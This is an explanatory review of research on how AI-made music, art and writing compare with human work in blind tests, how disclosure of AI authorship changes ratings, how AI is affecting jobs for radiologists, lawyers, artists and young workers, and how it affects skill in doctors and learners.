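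In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97 per cent could not tell AI music from human music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), each person heard only three rock clips, two by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Someone guessing by coin toss would label all three correctly one time in eight. If Deezer counted only a perfect answer as a success, listeners did much worse than that, which would mean that something in those clips misled them. Three clips are too few to show how people would do with music in general. Still, AI music has improved a lot. *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox* tested an older system, and its 32 listeners identified the composer correctly 66 per cent of the time and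 found the human music more musical.

### Which work people prefer

Porter and Machery also asked 696 other people to rate ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's more highly than the human poets'. Porter and Machery think this is because the AI poems were easier to understand. Davis agrees, and accepts that someone may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, but he has no doubt that the real Whitman is far better than the imitation. He also suspects that more accessible poets, such as Longfellow or Dorothy Parker, would have been rated more highly than Eliot and Plath.

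The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite in Alexander's test were both by AI, and so were the top two among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that people called their own favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. This gap appeared for all 50 pictures, whether made by AI or by a person. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may feel moved by it and conclude that a person must have made it. The data are consistent with both explanations. In either case, many people who dislike AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it.

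*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary prose by 28 writers with prose by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. The models received the same instructions.

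The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. Its middle column shows the paper's odds ratios converted to percentages.

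| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Lay readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Lay readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The training changed the experts' minds and cost a median of $81 per author. The writers would have earned about $25,000 for a 100,000-word book. The $81 doesn't include the editing needed to turn raw text into a publishable novel, but the gap is wide enough to affect what writers, illustrators and translators can earn.

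The AI beat writers imitating the same authors, but the researchers left the authors' original passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them. The trained models had learned from everything an author had published, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they had read before. The instructions also supplied the plot. The study is good evidence that AI can write a better page in Marilynne Robinson's style than a gifted young writer can, but it doesn't show that AI could have invented that style or sustained it for 300 pages.

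Results from 2026 are closer to a draw. More than 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz and chose the AI passages 54 per cent of the time, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of its picks weren't especially good. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who judged stories blind found little difference in quality between human and LLM stories. Of the 11 qualities they rated, only authenticity and elaboration differed reliably, and both favoured the AI.

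### Why experts and lay readers part

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons lay and expert judges in the literary study gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose long sentences are a large part of his style. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to what a passage left unsaid. Two experts criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining the characters' embarrassment in a smart restaurant, and both preferred the version in which the narrator admits only that she didn't know what yogurt was.

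Experts also agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. This suggests that experts were responding to something in the text, although people who have studied in similar programmes may have learned similar tastes.

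Part of the reason is probably that experts have read more. A lay reader may find a phrase beautiful that an editor has already cut from thirty manuscripts. Before the AI's extra training, experts disliked the passages that AI-detection software most easily identified, partly because these were full of clichés, but lay readers didn't mind them. After the training, the software caught only 3 per cent of the AI passages, down from 97, and the experts' objections largely disappeared. The experts had been noticing habits that developers can remove. Some were shaken to learn that they had chosen AI passages, and one wondered, "What's the thing that is mine alone?"

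Untrained readers misjudged poems long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students who weren't told who wrote the poems praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and sneered at a sonnet by John Donne. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers fooled even experts, but Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, says that a mediocre critic can spot them today. If viewers learn to see the patterns in current AI work, some of its wins in blind comparisons may look strange in fifty years.

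### Better pieces that resemble each other

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some people ask GPT-4 for ideas before writing a very short story. Readers rated those stories as more creative than stories written without AI, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI's ideas were also more like one another, which readers can't notice when they compare only two passages.

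Suppose a hundred people enter a story competition and each asks the same AI model for an idea. If thirty of them get the idea of a lonely lighthouse keeper, each may well write a better story than she would have alone, but the judges will have to read thirty stories about lighthouse keepers. No single writer has a reason to turn down the help, because the repetition is a problem for the people who read all the entries.

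ChatGPT's imitations in the poetry study show the same tendency, as all five of its Eliot poems contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Extra training may reduce this tendency less than it reduces clichés. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with more than 51,000 AI stories and found that AI's narrative choices distinguished its fiction from human fiction even after researchers removed differences in surface style. The trained models that won over the experts didn't have to make most of those choices, because researchers had told them what should happen.

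Using AI to judge writing could make AI stories even more alike. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, an LLM that scored the same stories as the human judges strongly favoured those written by AI. A developer who used such a model to grade stories during training would be training AI to write more of the kind of story that AI graders already favour.

A single AI work may still be original. Alexander included an AI picture of a bird and said he had never seen a person paint that type of bird. Many thrillers written by people also resemble each other, but their writers have read and lived through different things, while millions of people now take their ideas from a few models.

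### Chiang's ten thousand choices

The writer Ted Chiang argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that AI can't make art, however well it does in blind comparisons, because art results from making many choices. Writing a story of 10,000 words takes roughly 10,000 choices, while typing a prompt of 100 words takes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either with something like the average of what other writers have done, which is bland, or by copying one writer's choices, which is derivative. Chiang also denies that large choices, such as the plot, matter more than small ones. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if every sentence were replaced with another that meant the same.

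An obvious reply is that people who work with AI also make choices when they prompt, select and edit. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that Chiang ignores the many ways people might use the technology, and points to the camera, which automated realist painting. Chiang had anticipated the comparison. He thinks photography didn't seem like art at first because nobody could see how many choices it allowed, and that photographers then discovered a vast number. He doubts that a text prompt allows nearly as many.

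Selecting an image contributes less than it may seem to. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. But if an artist picks an image, asks for changes to part of it and picks again, hundreds of times, the decisions add up and each depends on the last. The film director Bennett Miller worked this way with the image generator DALL-E 2, making more than 100,000 images to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. Chiang accepts that someone who controls a program that closely deserves to be called an artist. He objects that companies want to sell tools that produce a lot from very little effort, and Miller couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E.

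With that concession, Chiang's argument is about how much control the user has, and it doesn't rule out using AI. Counting choices also fits some art badly. Marcel Duchamp made hardly any of the choices that shaped the urinal he submitted to an exhibition, yet Alexander cites a 2004 survey in which art professionals named it the most influential artwork of the twentieth century. Chiang could answer that Duchamp was saying something by submitting it, but that relies on Chiang's other argument, that language and art need somebody who intends to communicate, which doesn't depend on the number of choices.

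Chiang also wrote in 2024 that the fiction LLMs produced was terrible. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI wasn't writing good poetry. Chiang attributed the poor quality to the nature of the technology, but Oliver thought the reason was still a mystery. The literary study supports Oliver about the quality of prose, but it isn't evidence about whether a model means anything by a sentence.

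Copyright in the United States also depends on what a person contributed, because only a human can be an author. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author. The Office said the same year that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to count as its authors, though they can own what they add by editing, selecting or arranging. On the same reasoning, in 2023 it had protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the pictures themselves, which came from an image generator. A publisher that puts an unedited AI picture on a book cover may therefore be unable to stop a rival from using it, which is one commercial reason to keep paying artists.

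### What changes when readers know

People usually rate the same work lower if they think AI made it. In the poetry study, people told that AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people told that a person had, regardless of who wrote them. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, in which readers rated writing 6.2 per cent lower on average when they learned that AI was involved. Nothing the researchers tried, including presenting the work as a collaboration and making the AI seem more human, reliably removed the penalty.

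A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both by Claude, and labelled the author as a person, as an AI or not at all. On a scale of 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label and 4.52, about 4 per cent lower, with the AI label. The study was too small to tell a gap of that size from chance, so it doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments.

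Readers estimated that the story took about 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and about 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Those who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, even among readers who knew that AI had written it, but people may assume that a story they like took longer to write.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews experiments in which an AI label made people like classical music less but made no difference to electronic music, which listeners may expect to sound artificial. In the paper's own experiment, listeners' general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked AI music.

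Some of this is prejudice. In the poetry study, the AI label lowered ratings for 13 of 14 qualities. The 14 included rhythm and sound, so readers must have marked down at least one of those two for no good reason, since a label can't change how a line scans. Other ratings can reasonably depend on the author. The widower, for example, wants to know that somebody else has felt his grief. A reader may also find a poem less moving once she learns that a human poet made up a bereavement and passed it off as true. She hasn't misjudged the words, because she also cared whether the loss was real.

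The experiments on writing give some support to this second explanation. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports them, the label lowers ratings by making the work seem less authentic. Yet the blind judges in the 2026 story study rated AI's stories as slightly more authentic than people's. Authenticity of tone is evidently different from authenticity of origin, which no reader can detect by reading carefully. Similarly, Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, relays the objection that Alexander's quiz measured reactions to image files without any context, not to art.

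If people have a real interest in who made a work, they need somebody to tell them. *StoryScope* reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in March 2026 after claims that it was about 78 per cent AI-generated. DW reports that 52 per cent of people in Deezer's survey said they were uncomfortable about not being able to tell AI music from human music. A blind test is the right way to measure how good the words or notes are, but it removes the information these people wanted. If the value of a human maker can't be measured on the same scale as quality, no single rating could combine the two, even if raters knew who made the work.

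### Ninety thousand songs a day

Outside experiments, AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening on the streaming service Deezer, although people upload them in large numbers. Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, almost 75,000 in April 2026 and about 90,000 by June. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the June figure was more than half of all uploads on peak days.

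Even that overstates the real audience. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play a track repeatedly and collect royalties. If the fraudulent share is still about the same, real people listening to AI music account for less than half of one per cent of all streams.

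Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so most subscribers never come across them. Many of the tracks may not have been meant for people to hear. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that listeners have rejected AI music, and some AI acts have found an audience elsewhere. According to DW, one reached the top of a country music download chart in November 2025. Another, the Velvet Sundown, had a million monthly listeners on Spotify that summer before it revealed that it was a "synthetic music project".

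## Whether professionals are losing work to AI

AI can outperform professionals in a test without taking any work from them, because employers, clients and governments decide who gets the work. It can also take work that it does worse than they do, if it is cheap enough. Test scores therefore can't show what has happened to jobs and pay, which differs between doctors, lawyers and artists.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

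In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him as saying it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists than it had ten years ago. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent from the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open jobs for radiologists, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

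Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images. He was partly right about image analysis. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but Emanuel and his co-authors accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. They check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is and discuss it with other doctors, and some carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software speeds up the reading, radiologists spend more time on everything else.

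Faster reading can also increase the number of scans. If software cuts the time it takes to read each scan by 20 per cent and doctors then order 25 per cent more scans, radiologists will work the same hours as before. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and quicker. But the population was also ageing and more people had health insurance, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from AI.

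Finally, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital would lose money by letting even very accurate software work alone. A government could change that rule, as Utah did for some prescriptions, so radiologists' experience is a poor guide to what would happen without it. Herpfer himself thinks most jobs are safe only until AI can do all of their tasks.

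Other clinical jobs are growing too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), the official American forecast, projects that employment of nurse practitioners will grow by 41 per cent between 2025 and 2035, faster than in any other occupation.

### Lawyers, and people who do without them

The American legal services industry employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, roughly 20,800 more than a year earlier (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*). LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* reports that 93.4 per cent of 2024 law graduates had jobs within ten months, the highest rate on record, although employers hired them before the current AI models came out.

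The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects legal occupations to grow about as fast as the average for all jobs, which is 3.5 per cent over the decade. This is weak evidence that lawyers are safe from AI, because the Bureau assumes that technology will improve at its historical pace. It has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in each industry, and it acknowledges that its methods would probably fail if progress became much faster.

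The clearest change is among people who go to court without a lawyer. For nearly two decades, between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone representing themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that the share reached 16.8 per cent in fiscal 2025. They compared these cases with prisoners' cases in the same districts to account for changes that would affect both groups, such as a new court fee or a local backlog. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' cases, or by 5.7 points after they adjusted for an earlier trend.

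The increase was largest where people have to write a long complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 per cent to 38 per cent, but in intellectual property cases it hardly changed. There was no increase in California's small-claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form. This pattern fits the idea that AI made drafting easier, although Zhang and colleagues can't tell who used it.

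Lawyers may not have lost much work to people who represent themselves. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, the number of cases with a self-represented party grew by 86 per cent, but the number in which everyone had a lawyer also grew, by 21 per cent, though it is still 3 per cent below its 2019 level. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was about 12 per cent above its 2010s trend. Many of the new litigants would probably have dropped their claims if they had needed to hire a lawyer.

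Companies could also use AI to do more of their own legal work, but there is little sign that they are hiring lawyers to do it. Of lawyers employed in the private sector, 29.0 per cent worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7 per cent in 2019. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can file an imperfect complaint, but a company buying another company needs correct documents, and the best AI system still fails about three-quarters of the tasks on Harvey's benchmark.

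The 100 largest American law firms raised their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025, while hours barely changed at the 50 of them covered by another survey. Cheaper firms gained more hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients are moving routine work to cheaper firms, which use AI more, and that the clients who stay with expensive firms care less about price.

Average prices can rise in this way even if no client pays more for the same work. Suppose a firm bills 100 hours of routine work at $600 an hour and 100 hours of difficult work at $1,000, for an average of $800. If half of the routine work leaves, the average rises to about $867. But the firm's revenue would fall, so the largest firms must also have raised their prices or found more expensive work. Clients were moving work between firms long before ChatGPT, and nobody has shown how much AI has added to this.

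### Illustrators, writers and translators

Artists were exposed to competition from AI earlier than doctors or lawyers, as much because of how people buy art as because of how good AI is at making it. Nobody needs a licence to illustrate a book, so a publisher can switch to AI without waiting for a change in the law. Freelancers sell their work by the piece, so the publisher can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. Many buyers also need only adequate work. A plumbing company that wants a drawing of a tap for its website probably won't pay extra for a better drawing.

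The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts, design and media. WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook* (2026), which reprints the bureau's projections, shows employment falling by 2035 by 2.9 per cent for fine artists, including illustrators, 1.7 per cent for graphic designers and 0.3 per cent for writers, but rising by 4.2 per cent for art directors. One possible reason is that art directors choose pictures rather than make them, as illustrators do, and AI has made it cheaper to have more pictures to choose from.

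Translators' prospects have worsened too. The Bureau lowered its forecast for them in April 2025, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. About a third of translators are self-employed.

Changes in pay are harder to attribute to AI. Adobe, which sells design software, reports that between 2015 and 2025 median pay after inflation fell by 12.1 per cent for fine artists and 1.2 per cent for graphic designers, but rose by 17.4 per cent for animators and special effects artists. That period starts seven years before ChatGPT came out, and the figures don't show when in the decade pay fell.

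These pay figures also leave out the self-employed, who do much of the work in these fields. The Bureau's pay survey covers 53,070 art directors, while its projections, which include the self-employed and some other workers, cover 140,200. A freelance illustrator whose commissions have halved since 2022 still works as an illustrator, and her lost income doesn't appear in the pay survey. Artists have probably lost more work to AI than doctors or lawyers have, but their losses are the hardest to measure.

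### How a worse substitute can win

Clients who could easily check a professional's work might not need the professional, so those who do hire one may accept a worse version without knowing it. Fortune reported that in 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave government clients in Australia and Canada two reports that turned out to be full of fabrications.

The person who saves money may also not be the person who is harmed. Suppose an agency pays a translator $200 for a medicine leaflet, and software would cost it $50. If one machine translation in a hundred contains a mistake that does $20,000 of harm to patients, the agency saves $150 a leaflet while patients lose an average of $200. Unless the patients can trace the mistake and make the agency pay, the agency will make more money with the software.

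The writer Cory Doctorow blames much of the risk to jobs on AI salespeople, who can persuade a boss that AI can do a worker's job whether or not it can. The boss may quickly learn that it can't if customers complain, but a bad translation or a weak contract can go unnoticed for years.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but makes production only slightly more efficient. When a machine makes something much cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and both create work. So-so automation saves little, so it takes tasks from workers without creating much new work. A helpline chatbot that costs almost as much as the staff it replaces would be an example.

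The term fits AI illustration less well because the publisher may save almost the whole fee. It will spend the savings, but probably not on another illustrator.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI's work is good enough for a manager to use. They gave 41 LLMs more than 6,000 kinds of task that are at least partly text-based. People with experience of each job scored the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the work was minimally sufficient without editing, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

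Overall, 60 per cent of the results scored at least 7, 49.7 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and only about 10 per cent were usable but worse. Fortune's headline about an earlier version, that AI is still just "minimally sufficient" most of the time, undersells these results. Legal work had the lowest success rate, with 49.8 per cent scoring at least 7.

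The 40 per cent that needed editing are probably a greater danger to clients. A manager who knows the work will correct or discard them, but one who has dismissed the people who knew it may send them out uncorrected.

The best AI models are also improving at these tasks. Their success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in spring 2024 to more than 70 per cent in autumn 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that success rates will reach 88 to 97 per cent on most of the tasks by 2030 if progress continues at that pace, which they treat as a fast scenario. Because success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, they expect AI to improve at many kinds of work at once and workers to have some warning.

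### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. Economists look for this in "exposed" occupations, where an LLM could speed up a large share of the tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, warns that exposure does not imply job loss.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 and uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than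 if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier.

Older workers showed no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay did not fall in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, instead of to help them do the tasks.

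Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers fared worse in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be written down, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that LLMs first learn what is in books, although graded feedback may be narrowing the gap between the two kinds of knowledge.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. They point out that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed.

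They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it singles out young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI, but the arithmetic is correct.

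Interest rates are a weaker explanation for what happened later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* mentions over-hiring during the pandemic as another possible cause of young workers' difficulties. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later fall looks like more than a correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

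Earlier recessions are another reason for caution. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public employment data to compare young workers with older ones, in exposed industries and in others. On this comparison, young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 16 per cent. They also fell behind by between 15 and 18 per cent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before LLMs existed. The exposed industries lost older workers as well in those recessions, but this time the number of older workers held steady, which is some evidence of a different cause.

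Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't is a more direct test, but the results so far conflict. Meng and Chen cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that American firms slowed their hiring of juniors after adopting AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no such effect in Denmark.

Young doctors and lawyers may be better protected than young workers in general. The heaviest recent losses in occupations exposed to AI were among customer service staff and some secretaries and salespeople, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The record hiring of law graduates in 2024 suggests that firms still wanted juniors. If firms start to hire fewer, the effect on their senior staff would take years to appear, because today's partners were hired as trainees years ago.

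## What happens to skill and training when AI does the work

Professionals who keep their jobs can still lose skills by relying on AI, which researchers call deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey from 2026 in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers use the term never-skilling when trainees fail to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start.

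### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that installed software for spotting growths in the bowel near the end of 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

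Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to a marker on the screen become less focused when they have to look without it. An earlier experiment is consistent with this, since doctors' eyes moved less across the image when such software was running.

But the clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for adenomas, but nobody recorded how long they took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also finds it unclear how patients came to be in the group without AI. These patients were a little younger than the earlier ones, and doctors find adenomas more than twice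 as often in people of 60 and over as in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for whether a patient had reached 60, but not for finer differences in age. Detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those early rates had been high by chance, though chance is a poor explanation for a fall at all four clinics.

The result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on the days with AI, below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the software only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the doctors' skill may not have changed much.

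*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed each of 13 doctors before they used AI software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found any polyp that looked at least 5 millimetres across.

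| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. But about 17 months had passed, and the less experienced doctors would probably have improved in that time anyway, so the software could have slowed their progress without this being visible in the results. Three of them also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last stage.

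The Polish and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect may wear off. The difference in measures may also matter. The Polish doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, so they may mostly have been missing small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

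In the longest study, from Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one hospital for three years, with detection software in half of the examination rooms. Their paper, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients and found no decline in detection in the rooms without the software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even in those rooms, while weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the software. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it is unclear whether the better doctors improved because of it.

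Together, the three studies make it plausible that doctors who are used to having AI on some days look less carefully on days without it, but they give little sign of lasting damage. None of them followed doctors who had used AI for every patient over several years, as doctors probably would in a hospital that trusted the software, and none included complete beginners.

### Beginners who get the answer

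A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain has to consider several explanations at once. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of more than 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1 per cent of patients had a heart attack or a closely related condition, and more than half had a problem outside the heart. If AI always lists the possible causes, trainees learn to compare lists but get no practice in making one.

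Ke and colleagues describe this danger in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Nature Medicine, 2026). According to Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026), they think a student who gets answers from AI may never learn to reason through a case or know when to check the AI, and may stop noticing when she is unsure. Nobody has yet shown this happening in medical trainees. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes Ke and colleagues' article as a model of a risk and a plan for research.

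The existing experiments tested other people on other skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, American adults solved 12 problems with fractions, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, ready to give the solution. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People who had used the version with GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the others. They also skipped 20 per cent, against 11 per cent, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

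That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers had removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers instead removed people based on a short test that everyone first took without help. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping could now be due to chance.

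How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may already have been keener on fractions. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just warmed up by working through 11 problems themselves. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that copying answers is poor practice, but much less evidence that it causes a lasting loss of skill.

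Programmers show a similar split. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Those who worked with AI did worse on average in a quiz afterwards. Within that group, developers who asked the AI to explain things still learned the library, while those who had it write or repair the code scored far lower. Again, the developers chose how to use the AI, and the experiment was small.

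### Tutors that make the learner work

Researchers can test the effect of a tool's design more cleanly, because they can randomly assign people to different versions. Bastani and colleagues did this with high-school students learning mathematics. According to Yao's account, students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got grades 48 per cent higher on practice problems but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints also got higher practice grades. Their exam grades did not fall, but they don't seem to have risen either.

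Students need more than correct answers to learn. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which students gained nothing from an LLM's answers even after experts had verified them.

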